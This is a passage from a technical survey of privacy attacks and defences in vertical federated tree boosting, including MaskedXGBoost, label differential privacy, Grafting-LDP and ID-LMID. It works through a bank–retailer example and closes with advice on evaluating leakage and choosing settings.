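MaskedXGBoost, Zhang and colleagues' method (2025), is designed to keep noise out of the gradient sums the retailer computes. The retailer designs separate noise for each candidate split, and the bank adds it to the gradients. The noise adds up to zero across the customers on the left of the split, but it can take any value for those on the right because the retailer never sums their gradients.

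For the cut at 300, the retailer might send the noise in the second row of the table below.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Noise | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Value the retailer receives | 0.0 | −1.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +2.2 | −0.2 | −2.1 | +1.3 |

The retailer adds 0.0, −1.6 and 0.1 and gets −1.5, the correct sum for A, B and C. The bank also sends the exact total for all eight customers, which is 0, so the sum for the right side must be 1.5. The retailer can then calculate the gain and report its best score.

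In this simple form, the bank could look for the group whose noise adds up to zero and work out who spends less than 300. The retailer therefore adds a third, smaller part to everyone's noise that doesn't cancel, and only this part makes the sums less accurate. The bank receives several sets of noise for each split and combines them using random weights that it keeps secret.

Only those weights protect the labels, and the retailer can work them out. The retailer made the noise and can keep a copy. If there is one set of noise, the bank can only add or subtract it at an agreed strength, so the retailer can try both and see which gives plausible gradients. If there are three sets, the retailer can estimate the three weights by ordinary linear regression on thousands of customers' values. With 30,000 customers, this would recover each gradient to within about 1%. The retailer could then read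 the labels from the signs of the gradients.

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes the retailer doesn't know the noise, so it doesn't cover this case. They did test an attacker who knew the noise and used a neural network trained on simulated gradients. The attacker's guesses were right about half the time under a strict privacy budget, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try regression. The bank could stop the attack by adding its own noise, but that noise would not cancel, so the accuracy loss would return.

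The retailer's guarantee also applies only to each message separately, and the proof requires a privacy budget above 0.69 for every set of noise. With 32 candidate splits and one set for each, the total for a single node is more than 22. The bank still learns which customers went left at the winning split, so it can combine splits and infer the customers' order, as in SecureBoost.

The method was the most accurate of the private ones in tests on six datasets, with 60 trees of depth 6 and label budgets from 0.5 to 8. On the first credit dataset and Adult, FederBoost came close on average at a label budget of 0.5, but it was less stable. Zhang and colleagues give the AUCs only as plots. If the retailer can remove the method's noise, however, the comparison with direct noise is not very informative, because direct noise does hide the labels.

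MaskedXGBoost's speed advantage is smaller than it first appears. It trained a tree in 1.5 to 11 seconds, about 3.6 to 6.7 times faster than Paillier encryption, but its traffic grows with the number of customers multiplied by the number of candidate splits. For one node with 1,000 customers and 32 candidates, it sends 1.2 MB, compared with 2.1 MB for encryption and 16 KB for the other noise methods. For ten features with 32 candidates each, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 12.8 MB for MaskedXGBoost and 2.7 MB for encryption.

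### The four designs side by side

| Design | What gets the noise | Whose data it protects | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FederBoost (2020) | Each customer's bucket on each feature | The passive party's features, one at a time | 0.15 to 0.41 points of AUC at ε = 4; unstable at a budget of 1 |
| OpBoost, global mapping (2022) | Each feature value, on a scale of 1 to 10 | The passive party's features, mainly by making each value hard to tell from nearby ones | 5.27 times the error at 0.64 per unit; 1.002 times at 2.56 |
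| FEVERLESS (2022) | Gradients, with secure aggregation | The label holders | Direct noise, its two-party equivalent, was unstable even at ε = 8 |
| MaskedXGBoost (2025) | Gradients and Hessians, with noise that mostly cancels | Intended for both sides, but the retailer can remove the noise on the labels | Smaller than for direct noise |

The privacy budgets in the table are not comparable because FederBoost's covers any change in one feature's value, OpBoost's covers a change of one unit of distance in one feature's value, and MaskedXGBoost's covers one message.

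None of these papers reports how well the label holder's model would perform with its own columns alone, a figure a bank needs before it accepts any noise. On Fang and colleagues' commercial dataset, the partner's data added 0.044 to the AUC. A loss of 0.004, as with FederBoost at ε = 4, would leave most of that gain. Much stronger noise could eliminate it, and the bank would then have shared its customer list without any benefit.

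## Limiting what branch assignments say about labels

Noise on the retailer's features does little to protect the bank's labels, because the retailer still learns which of its splits the bank chose and which customers fell on each side. Hiding these customer lists with cryptography would solve this, but it would be slow and add a lot of network traffic. Several defences that need less computation and communication leave the lists visible but make them less informative about who defaulted.

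### Building the first trees alone

The first tree's lists reveal the most, so Cheng and colleagues propose a variant called reduced-leakage SecureBoost. The bank builds the first tree alone from its own columns and does not share the leaves, and the retailer joins at the second tree.

Their argument that the later lists are safer starts from the new gradients. If the model gives a customer a probability *p* of default, the gradient has size 1 − *p* for a defaulter and *p* for anyone else, with opposite signs. If the average size is μ₁ for defaulters and μ₀ for the others, a leaf with *n*₁ defaulters and *n*₀ others has a gradient sum of about *n*₀μ₀ − *n*₁μ₁. The algorithm looks for leaves where this sum is far from zero. If μ₀ and μ₁ are equal, only leaves with unequal numbers of the two labels have such a sum. But if μ₀ is 0.6 and μ₁ is 0.2, a leaf with 50 defaulters and 50 others has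 a sum of 20, and its list reveals nothing about their labels. A wide gap between μ₀ and μ₁ therefore helps the bank, and Cheng and colleagues set out to prove that purer leaves in the first tree widen it.

The proof needs many customers and few leaves, so that averages can stand in for individuals and λ hardly matters. It also needs equally common labels and a starting prediction such as 0.5. Even under these conditions, the last step is wrong. With *N* customers in each class, the gap is

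$$|\mu_0 - \mu_1| = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\sum_j n_j\,(p_j - \theta_j)\Big|$$

where leaf *j* has *n*ⱼ customers, a share θⱼ of defaulters and a predicted probability *p*ⱼ. The proof moves the absolute value inside the sum, which stops the leaves from cancelling each other. Take two leaves of equal size with 90% and 10% defaulters. Their predictions are 0.83 and 0.17, so one leaf contributes −0.07 per customer and the other +0.07, and the gap is zero however pure the leaves are.

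There is a simpler reason to expect some protection, but it holds only if the bank's own features predict default well. In the leaf with 90% defaulters, the defaulters now have gradients of size 0.17 and the others 0.83, so the leaf's sum is close to zero and a second tree that repeated the same grouping would gain almost nothing. Suppose instead that the bank's best split on age separates only F from the other seven customers. The new gradients are −0.40 for F, −0.55 for A, B and C, and +0.45 for the rest. In the second tree, the retailer's cut at 300 has a gain of 1.21, slightly more than it had in the first tree without the defence. The retailer receives the same list as before, and its guess is still right for seven of the eight customers.

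Cheng and colleagues cite the fall in mean leaf purity from the first tree to the second as evidence for the defence, and they consider a purity just over 60% safe. But the reported purities are lower than the share of the most common label, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. The accuracy results are clearer. With the features divided equally between two parties, the defence lowered the AUC from 0.846 to 0.842 on the first dataset and from 0.770 to 0.768 on the second.

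Ren and colleagues extend the idea to any number of local trees as a countermeasure to their instance clustering attack, which groups customers by how often they share a leaf. On the synthetic dataset where the attack recovered up to 84% of the labels, ten local trees reduced the leakage by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%. The attack was still right for 63% of the labels if the 25.1% is a relative reduction, or 59% if it means percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. One local tree appears to be too few, since in *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, common default settings combined with one local tree protected the labels worse than any of the tuned alternatives.

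Two open-source platforms already offer this defence. FATE's *Hetero SecureBoost* documentation lists a "complete secure tree" option, which Ren and colleagues equate with one local tree. SecretFlow's *Vertically Federated XGB (SecureBoost)* documentation describes an option to train the first tree only on the label holder's data. FATE's page also claims that the framework reveals no private information, whereas SecretFlow's warns that SecureBoost isn't provably secure and recommends a version based on secure multiparty computation when data security is a concern.

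### Randomising the labels

The bank can also alter the labels before training. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) defines label differential privacy by the ordinary formula for differential privacy, except that the two datasets compared differ only in one person's label. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which randomly switches some labels to another class, much as FederBoost randomly moves some samples to another bucket. With two classes, the bank leaves 62% of the labels unchanged at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2.

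The bank then runs the normal protocol on the altered labels. Everything the retailer receives, including the lists from every tree, comes from those labels, so the privacy budget stays at ε however many trees the parties train. If the bank added noise to the gradients instead, the total would grow with each tree.

The guarantee limits how much a customer's own label can change what the retailer sees, but it doesn't hide general patterns. Suppose 3,000 customers spend less than 300 and all of them defaulted. At ε = 1, the bank flips about 800 of their labels, but the cut at 300 remains by far the best. The retailer can then correctly guess that the whole group defaulted. ID2Graph, which looks for groups of customers who share leaves, can therefore still score well on a model trained with label differential privacy, particularly if the leaves are large.

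The bank has the opposite problem in small leaves, because the errors don't average out. The table shows how often the majority of the altered labels is wrong in a leaf where all customers have the same true label.

| Customers in the leaf | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| 7 | 25% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 10% | 0.7% | Below 0.01% |

Each extra level of a tree roughly halves the number of customers per leaf, so deep trees make more of these errors. They also choose worse splits near the bottom. At ε = 1, the difference in default rates between two groups shrinks to 46% of its true size, and the gain shrinks to about 21%. The best cut is still easy to identify in a node with thousands of customers, but in a node with 20, the choice of cut is often due to chance. This affects splits on both parties' features equally, unlike noise on the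 retailer's features.

Ghazi and colleagues keep more labels correct by using an estimate of how likely each label is. Suppose a customer's credit grade is A with probability 50%, B with 40%, and C or D with 5% each. Plain randomised response at ε = 1 reports the right grade 48% of the time. If the bank applies randomised response to only A and B, and picks one of them at random when the true grade is C or D, it reports the right grade 66% of the time with the same privacy guarantee. In multi-stage training, the bank divides the customers into groups, trains a model on the altered labels of the first group, and uses the model's predictions as the estimates for the next. The bank uses each label only once, so ε doesn't grow.

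With two classes, this rule can remove the information the model needs. At ε = 1, if the estimated probability of one label is above 73%, the rule always reports that label, whatever the true label is. A bank that knew only that 78% of borrowers repay would report that nobody defaulted. Estimating the probability for each customer avoids this in uncertain cases, but when the first model is confident about a customer, the bank trains on that model's prediction instead of the customer's label. Ghazi and colleagues tested the method on neural networks, and trees with small leaves are probably less tolerant of wrong labels.

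### Regrowing damaged subtrees

The 2023 paper that introduced ID2Graph also proposed Grafting-LDP, which repairs some of this damage after training. Here "LDP" means label differential privacy, not the local differential privacy that protects the retailer's features. The parties first train a random forest on altered labels. The bank then checks each tree against the true labels, starting at the leaves, and regrows the damaged parts by itself, using the true labels and its own columns.

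Suppose the bank alters only G's label, from 0 to 1. The tree still splits spend at 300. Among the other five customers, F and G now count as defaulters, so the retailer's cut at 500 looks slightly better than the age cut that separates F. The tree gets three leaves:

| Node | Majority by altered labels | Majority by true labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Default | Default | Sound |
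| D, E | No default | No default | Sound |
| F, G, H | Default | No default | Damaged |
| D to H, the parent of the last two leaves | No default | No default | Sound |

A leaf counts as damaged if the two majorities differ. The bank checks a parent only if one of its children is damaged. If the parent is also damaged, the bank moves up another level. Here the parent is undamaged, so the bank deletes the cut at 500 and splits customers D to H on age, which separates F from the other four. The repaired tree classifies all eight customers correctly.

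Implementations should follow the paper's written description, because its pseudo-code returns "true" for damage when the majorities match, so it would regrow the undamaged parts and leave the damaged ones. The check also misses some errors. If the bank had altered C's label instead of G's, the tree would have split at 200 and put C with D to H. The majorities would match in both leaves, so the bank would keep the misplaced threshold.

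The retailer doesn't learn about the repair. When the bank scores a new applicant, it runs the original tree first, asking the retailer the same questions, and then uses the answers in the repaired tree. The retailer still sees only what came from the altered labels, so the guarantee holds and the ID2Graph attack scores the same with or without the repair. This assumes that the bank keeps the repaired leaves and their predictions to itself, because they would reveal information about the true labels.

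Grafting suits forests because each tree learns independently. In boosting, changing one tree changes the gradients for all later trees, so the bank would have to retrain those trees without its partner. A bank that uses boosting could add a few trees of its own at the end, trained on the true labels, which the retailer would never see. The paper doesn't test this.

### Refusing to show informative nodes

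ID-LMID, the ID2Graph paper's other defence, leaves the labels alone and controls which nodes the retailer can see. It limits the mutual information between a customer's label, *Y*, and an indicator, *S*, of whether the customer is in a node. For each side, in or out of the node, the divergence *D* compares the mix of labels there with the mix overall:

$$D_{\text{side}} = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{side})\,\ln\frac{P(c \mid \text{side})}{P(c)}$$

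The mutual information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the share of customers on each side. An average can't be larger than its largest term, so

$$I(Y;S) = P(\text{in})\,D_{\text{in}} + P(\text{out})\,D_{\text{out}} \;\le\; \max(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$$

All three customers in the node with A, B and C defaulted, compared with half of all customers, so the divergence inside the node is ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Outside the node, one of five customers defaulted, so the divergence is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6 = 0.193. The mutual information is 3/8 × 0.693 + 5/8 × 0.193 = 0.380, which is below the bound of 0.693.

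The bank sets a threshold ξ and keeps the bound below it for every node the retailer can see. At ξ = 0.5, it rejects the cut at 300, although the true mutual information is under the threshold. The bound is stricter because mutual information can be low even when a small node reveals its customers' labels. If half of 10,000 customers defaulted and a node contains ten customers who all defaulted, the mutual information is only about 0.0007 nats, because the node includes so few people, but the retailer would know ten labels for certain. The bound for that node is 0.693, which is above the threshold.

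Under this rule, the bank refuses any of the retailer's candidate splits that would create a node above the threshold, because the retailer knows who is on each side of its own cuts. If one of its own splits would create such a node, the bank still makes the split but sends no lists and grows both branches alone. Among the retailer's seven cuts, only those at 350 and 500 pass at ξ = 0.5, since the others leave a side where everyone has the same label. The best gain available from spend falls from 1.143 to 0.500. If the bank uses the cut at 350, the retailer's guess is right for six customers instead of seven.

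To check the rule, the bank needs the number of customers with each label on each side of every candidate split. In random forests based on homomorphic encryption, the parties usually exchange these counts anyway. For boosting, the retailer has to send extra encrypted sums.

#### What the threshold guarantees

The ID2Graph paper concludes that an attacker can't get more than ξ of label information from the lists, whatever method it uses. This is true for one node, but the retailer sees many. Suppose that three trees split on three of the retailer's features, and the retailer sees these lists:

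| | A | B | C | F | D | E | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Second list | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Third list | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| True label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each list contains three defaulters and one other customer, so its bound is 0.131 nats, far below a threshold of 0.5. But the customers who appear on at least two lists are exactly the defaulters, so the lists together reveal all eight labels, or 0.693 nats. ID2Graph exploits this kind of overlap. Label differential privacy avoids this problem because its budget covers all the lists at once.

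The threshold may also be too high to have any effect. The largest possible divergence is ln(1/*s*), where *s* is the share of the rarest label, and a node reaches it only if everyone in it has that label. With two equally common labels, the maximum is 0.693, so any higher threshold allows every split. In that case, a threshold of 0.5 blocks only nodes where more than about 95% of customers share a label, and a threshold of 0.1 blocks nodes where more than about 72% do.

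Unequal class frequencies change these limits. If 22% of customers defaulted, a node where everyone defaulted has a divergence of 1.51, but a node where nobody did has only 0.25. At ξ = 0.5, the bank would hide groups with more than about 69% defaulters, but could show the retailer a group where everyone repaid. That may be acceptable if only defaults are sensitive.

#### A threshold on purity

In Ren and colleagues' other, simpler countermeasure, the bank grows the subtree below a node alone if the node's purity, the share of its customers with its most common label, exceeds a threshold. Purity and divergence rise together when the two labels are equally common in the whole dataset, but purity doesn't account for how common each label is there. If 92% of customers repaid, the root is already 92% pure, so a 90% threshold would exclude the retailer from the whole tree.

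The rule also checks a node after the split that created it. If the retailer made that split, it already knows that A, B and C are in the node, and may infer from the bank's silence that the node is pure. ID-LMID avoids this by blocking the retailer's split. Ren and colleagues found that the attack recovered fewer labels as the bank grew more nodes on its own, but they reported this only in a plot.

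Gao et al. (2024), in *Label Privacy Source Coding in Vertical Federated Learning*, use mutual information to prove an upper bound on label leakage for a method that they can optimise with the gradient boosting objective. Because this protection is limited, they also propose a two-phase version that adds perturbation during training, such as adversarial training, so that the parties can give up more accuracy for more privacy.

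### How the defences compared in 2023

The ID2Graph paper compared its two defences with reduced-leakage SecureBoost and two-stage randomised labels, using the same nine datasets and five-tree models it had used to evaluate the attack. It tested both ε and ξ at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and plotted each model's AUC against the attack's V-measure.

ID-LMID gave the best balance between accuracy and leakage in most settings. Grafting-LDP made forests trained on altered labels considerably more accurate without changing the attack's score. Results were similar against the simpler union attack and a version that adds clustering. The paper reports these results only as plots.

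The comparison tests ID-LMID only against attacks that existed before the defence, and none of them was designed to combine lists that each stay just below the threshold. The thresholds of 1 and 2 could also have no effect on some datasets. With two classes, a threshold of 1 can block a node only if the rarer label makes up less than 37% of the data, and a threshold of 2 only if it makes up less than 14%. The bank should therefore use its own data to compare the model's accuracy with the attack's score, instead of copying a value of ξ.

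The test was repeated with an active party (the bank) that had labels but no features. Reduced-leakage SecureBoost can't work here, because the bank has nothing to build the first tree from. Randomised labels were limited to one stage. ID-LMID was generally less accurate than before at the same threshold, since the bank couldn't continue splitting the nodes it withheld. Under Grafting-LDP, the bank could only replace a damaged subtree with a single leaf that predicts the true majority. ID-LMID and Grafting-LDP still gave a better balance than randomised labels alone.

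The paper also reports how many ciphertexts the parties exchanged. The table shows the average over all datasets as a percentage of the traffic without a defence.

| Defence | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ID-LMID, ξ = 0.5 | 36% | 68% |
| ID-LMID, ξ = 2 | 82% | 117% |
| Randomised labels, ε = 0.5 | 116% | 118% |
| Randomised labels, ε = 2 | 114% | 117% |
| Reduced-leakage SecureBoost | Not applicable | 80% |

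Randomised labels increase traffic because trees that fit noisy labels grow larger. Grafting adds no traffic because the bank does it alone. Reduced-leakage SecureBoost saves about a fifth because one of the five trees needs no messages, but with 100 trees it would save only about 1%. ID-LMID cut forest traffic by almost two thirds at ξ = 0.5, but it did so by excluding the bank's partner from many nodes, and a bank that pays for a retailer's data would want to know how much of it the model still uses.

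## Testing a deployment and choosing its settings

Most published figures for these attacks and defences come from public datasets and models with few trees. They are a poor guide to any one partnership, so the bank and the retailer have to measure their own exposure. The bank is responsible for its customers' default labels and the retailer for the customers' spending data, but both can follow the same steps. Each party names the possible attackers, lists the messages they receive, runs the attacks in a simulation, compares the results with what an attacker could guess without those messages, and repeats the test with other settings and with the defences on.

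### Attackers and messages

*A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker by what it wants, what it can do and what it already knows. The bank and the retailer could describe a semi-honest partner in these terms as follows.

| Data to protect | Possible attacker | What the attacker may already know | Attacks to run |
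|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spend | Bank | Typical spending from a survey; the spend of a few employees | Ordering customers from the ID lists; matching gradient sums; tagging gradients |
| An applicant's spend | Bank | The finished model and its predictions | Path restriction; the generative attack |
| Default labels | Retailer | The share of borrowers who default; a few customers' loan histories | Union attack; instance clustering; ID2Graph |
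| Customers' ages | Retailer | The ages of some loyalty-card holders | Grouping customers by the lists from the bank's splits |

Kang and colleagues exclude the last kind of attack as impractical because the passive party receives only gradients in the logistic regression and neural networks they study. In SecureBoost, the passive party also receives the ID lists from the bank's own splits.

If the phone company might share what it knows with either side, the tester should repeat each attack using the colluders' combined columns and messages. These tests matter most when the tree is public, because each extra colluder exposes more paths to the label attack that Wu and colleagues describe.

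The list of messages should come from the code or the full specification, because summaries may leave out messages such as the sums for rejected candidate splits, which Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos used in their attack. The tester can easily check the list by training on eight invented customers and printing everything each party can read after decryption. The tester should note who receives each message, whether it contains customer IDs and how often it is sent.

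The number of messages is a poor measure of leakage. Qian and colleagues trained six XGBoost trees on a credit dataset, which took about 120 exchanges when the label holder sent gradients and 36 when the feature owner sent ranks. The bank learns more about spend from the second method, even though it takes fewer exchanges.

Prediction requests, log files and trial runs belong on the list too. If the parties try ten settings of SecureBoost on the real data, the retailer receives ten sets of lists that all depend on the same labels.

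### Running the attacks

The bank doesn't have the retailer's columns, so it can't simulate the retailer exactly, but it can play both parties with its own data, for example by giving card payments at shops to a stand-in retailer. The division of columns should resemble the real one. *VertiBench* (Wu, Hou and He, 2023) found that the few real datasets for vertical federated learning mostly have parties of similar importance whose columns are only weakly correlated. Dividing one table into equal parts, as most experiments do, gives parties with strongly correlated columns. That probably exaggerates the success of attacks that depend on correlations between the two sides, such as the generative one.

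VertiBench includes two tools for dividing columns among parties more realistically. One draws each party's share of the columns from a probability distribution with a parameter α, and a small α tends to give one party most of the useful columns. The other searches for the division whose correlation between parties is closest to a chosen target between 0 and 1.

Some tests don't need a simulation. The union attack and instance clustering use only the ID lists, apart from one known label per cluster. Under SecureBoost, the bank has those lists and all the labels, so it can run both attacks after each real tree and stop training if the score passes a limit. The retailer can count from its own lookup table how many customers each set of thresholds leaves in the same range. In the earlier example with three splits on spend, customer C is alone in a range.

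If the bank will hold the finished model, the retailer should also test it with the attacks from *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, even if the parties plan to train with secure computation.

The tester then repeats each attack using only the attacker's own columns. Kang and colleagues define leakage as the difference between what the attacker knows after the attack and what it knew before. In the example, the retailer could run k-means on spend alone, which puts A to E in one group and F, G and H in the other. This places five of the eight customers in the right group. Knowing that the bank chose the cut at 300 raises that to seven, so the message leaks the groups of two more customers.

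The last step is to vary the depth, the number of trees and the number of buckets. Three values of each make 27 combinations, and running each combination five times with and without one defence makes 270 models. This is practical because the simulation doesn't need encryption, which lengthens training but doesn't change the splits. In *VFLAIR*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured the same accuracy with and without Paillier encryption, but training took 2.4 to 17 times as long with it. For each combination, the tester should record the model's AUC, the AUC of a model trained on the bank's columns alone, the attack's score and the score from the attacker's own columns.

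### Tree settings as a defence

Fewer and shallower trees give partners fewer lists and usually less informative ones. In 2023, Ren and colleagues turned the choice of settings into a search, which they extended in *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024). The search tries to make three quantities as small as possible:

- The loss of usefulness, which is 1 minus the AUC for two classes or 1 minus the accuracy for more.
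- The training cost, estimated by multiplying the numbers of encryptions, decryptions and additions by the average time each takes.
- The leakage, which is the accuracy of the instance clustering attack on a sample with equal numbers from each class. The search measures it after every shared tree and keeps the highest value.

These goals conflict, so the search returns a set of settings instead of a single best one. Suppose one setting has an AUC of 0.80, takes 60 seconds and leaks 62% of the labels. The search discards a second setting that has the same AUC but takes 80 seconds and leaks 65%. It keeps a third that takes 90 seconds and leaks 70%, because its AUC is 0.82. The remaining settings are called Pareto optimal, meaning that none of them can improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

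The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It trains and scores a model for each combination of settings in a batch, then mixes and randomly alters the combinations to make new ones. It keeps the best of the old and new combinations, favouring those that differ from the rest. It repeats this for 40 generations. Ren and colleagues compared the results with the default settings from FATE, those from VF²Boost, a faster system based on SecureBoost, and a third set in between.

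| Setting | Range searched | FATE | VF²Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees trained with the partner | 1 to 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Trees the label holder first trains alone | 1 to 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum depth | 1 to 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of customers used for each tree | 0.1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Purity above which the label holder continues alone | 0.1 to 1 (0.7 to 1 for two classes) | Not set | Not set |

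The researchers fixed the local tree and the 0.8 sampling rate for both systems to make the comparison fairer. They scored each method by its hypervolume, the volume between its set of results and a fixed worst point, so higher is better. Because they rescaled the three goals for each dataset, the rows below can't be compared with one another.

| Dataset | Records | Features (active, passive) | Classes | Defaults | Grid search | Bayesian optimisation | Multi-objective search |
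|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 2,000 | 5, 5 | 2 | 0.516 | 0.826 | 0.902 | 0.920 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 12, 13 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.746 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| Synthetic 2 | 10,000 | 5, 5 | 10 | 0.368 | 0.706 | 0.805 | 0.879 |
| Sensorless drive | 58,509 | 12, 36 | 11 | 0.134 | 0.822 | 0.964 | 0.968 |

The defaults did badly partly because there are only three of them, and hypervolume is higher for methods that cover many different compromises. But the plots show settings that beat the defaults on all three goals. Bayesian optimisation, which tuned each goal separately, came within 0.02 on three of the four datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from doing any tuning at all.

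Ren and colleagues also tested limits of 100 seconds and 60% leakage on the first synthetic dataset, penalising any setting that exceeded them. With the leakage limit, the search found settings that leaked about 3% less at the same AUC.

A bank that copies this method should search beyond 16 shared trees. That limit is below VF²Boost's default and far below the number in most models in use. The method measures accuracy on the test data, so the best of many settings will look slightly better than it is, and the bank should keep a third set of records for the final check. Some settings with low leakage may barely use the partner, such as a purity threshold below 0.78 on the credit data, where 78% of customers didn't default. The candidates should therefore include the bank-only model. The search should run on simulated data, because each trial with the real retailer sends the retailer more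 lists.

### Five errors of evaluation

**Accuracy on skewed labels.** Always predicting the more common label in Qian and colleagues' credit dataset would be about 93% accurate. Their random forest was 93.2% accurate, but its AUC was 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 of random ranking. XGBoost was 93.5% accurate, with an AUC of 0.823.

Balancing the classes, as Ren and colleagues do when they score their attack, creates a different problem, because the score can hide how many of the customers marked as defaulters did not default. Suppose 70 of 1,000 customers defaulted, and an attack correctly classifies 84% of defaulters and 84% of the others. It marks about 59 defaulters and 149 others as defaulters, so only 28% of the customers it marks defaulted. This is still four times the overall default rate, and the 149 people wrongly marked may be harmed too.

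**Comparing epsilons with different definitions.** Even within OpBoost, the protection a given ε provides depends on the number of steps in the scale. Li and colleagues used 10 steps, and Qian and colleagues tested the method with 50 buckets. At ε = 0.64, the noise leaves a customer on the correct step of the 10-step scale about 20% of the time. With 50 buckets, it leaves a customer near the middle within two buckets of the true one 56% of the time, and those five buckets also cover a tenth of the scale.

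Takahashi and colleagues tested label differential privacy's ε and ID-LMID's ξ at the same four values, but with two equally common labels, 0.5 is strict for ε and loose for ξ. A fair comparison measures how much each defence leaks at the same model AUC.

VFLAIR's defence score doesn't account for the success rate of random guessing. The score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance from an ideal in which the attack's success rate is zero and the model loses no accuracy. With two classes and no accuracy loss, a defence would score a perfect 1 if the attack were always wrong, even though the attacker could reverse every guess. A defence that reduced the attacker to random guessing, which is the best possible result, would score only 0.74.

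The union attack on random forests had an average V-measure of 0.196 on the Phishing dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.268 over five runs. Three runs at zero and two at 0.49 would give these figures. If so, a bank that tested only one random division of the columns would have had a 60% chance of concluding that nothing leaked. The tester should report the highest score as well as the average, since the real partnership has only one division.

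**A defence tested only against the attack it was built for may fail against others.** Ren and colleagues tested local trees and purity thresholds only against their own instance clustering attack. According to *LADSG* (2025), which proposes a defence for neural networks, most existing defences assume an attacker who uses a single source of leakage. New attacks can also get past older protections. LEA, the 2026 attack on neural networks by Jiang and colleagues, still works when the label holder adds noise to the gradients or compresses them. An attack designed to get past the defence is a better test. For ID-LMID, such an attack could combine several lists.

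### What the benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks are little help in testing tree models for leakage. VFLAIR runs 11 attacks and eight defences, all on neural networks, and the attacks don't include ID2Graph. For trees, it reports only accuracy and training time, on two datasets. VFLAIR's encryption times come from 512-bit keys, half the length of those Weng and colleagues used to test FATE. Qian and colleagues found that training time grows faster than key length.

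The only boosted-tree system VertiBench tests is FedTree, which it runs without encryption or noise. FedTree's accuracy changed little with how the columns were divided among the parties, but leakage, which VertiBench doesn't measure, may be more sensitive to the division. Kang and colleagues' evaluation covers only logistic regression and neural networks.

The tests by Takahashi and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues come closest to a benchmark for label leakage from trees. Both appear to use the same sensorless drive data, with 58,509 records and 11 classes, but one reports V-measure and the other accuracy. Running both attacks on that dataset with the same division and measure would be an easy first step toward a benchmark.

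### A choice for the bank and the retailer

The table lists the main options. The costs come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect.

| Option | What the bank can see | What the retailer can see | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trains alone | Nothing | Nothing | Loses the retailer's contribution, 0.044 of AUC in one commercial test |
| Retailer sends its buckets without noise | Every customer's bucket on every feature | Nothing about labels, if the bank keeps its splits to itself | 0.25 to 0.39 points of AUC with 16 buckets |
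| Retailer sends noised buckets, ε = 4 | The right bucket for about 78% of customers | As above | A further 0.15 to 0.41 points |
| SecureBoost with ten local trees | All sums and ID lists | ID lists from later trees | 1.6% of performance; the attack recovered 25.1% fewer labels |
| SecureBoost with ID-LMID, ξ = 0.5 | All sums and ID lists | Less informative lists, which may still reveal labels together | 68% of the usual traffic for XGBoost |
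| Federated forest with randomised labels and grafting | All sums and ID lists | Lists that depend on altered labels | About 15% more traffic; errors in small leaves |
| Secret sharing (HEP-XGB) | Its own winning splits and the tree's shape | The same for its own splits | 151 seconds per tree at 100 Mbps; some accuracy |
| Pivot, enhanced protocol | Which feature each node uses | The same | About 12 hours per tree |

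If only spend needs protection, secret sharing is the best choice. SecureBoost is unsuitable because a bank that tags its gradients can recover the order of the customers, and noise strong enough to hide the buckets made FederBoost unstable. With HEP-XGB, training 100 trees would take about four hours at 100 Mbps. The bank should receive only the decision for each applicant, since a score reveals more. The parties should check the accuracy on their own data. In Qian and colleagues' test, a secret-shared XGBoost had a lower AUC than the ordinary federated version on Adult (0.820 compared with 0.896) but a higher one on the credit data (0.854 compared with 0.823).

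If only the default labels need protection, the retailer can send its buckets without noise and let the bank train alone. The bank should skip the step in Tian and colleagues' protocol that tells the retailer how each split divided its buckets, and ask for new applicants' buckets instead. The retailer then learns who is applying, but nothing about who defaulted. Sending the buckets is close to handing over the spend column, so this works only if the law and the customers' consent allow the bank to see spend. Otherwise, the bank can use a forest with randomised labels and keep the leaves large so that the altered labels average out.

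Protecting both the labels and spend is harder. HEP-XGB hides spend from the bank, but the retailer still sees which of its cuts were chosen and can guess labels from them. Pivot's enhanced protocol hides the cut from its owner, but 100 trees would take about 50 days. A faster possibility is to randomise the labels before training with HEP-XGB, so that the chosen cuts depend on altered labels. The bank couldn't repair the trees by grafting, because it wouldn't know which customers are in each leaf. None of the papers behind these methods tested this combination, so the parties would have to simulate it first.

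The parties should compare the joint model with the bank's own model, since HEP-XGB lost part of the partner's contribution in the commercial test even without noise on the labels. If the remaining gain is no larger than the variation between runs, the bank should train alone.
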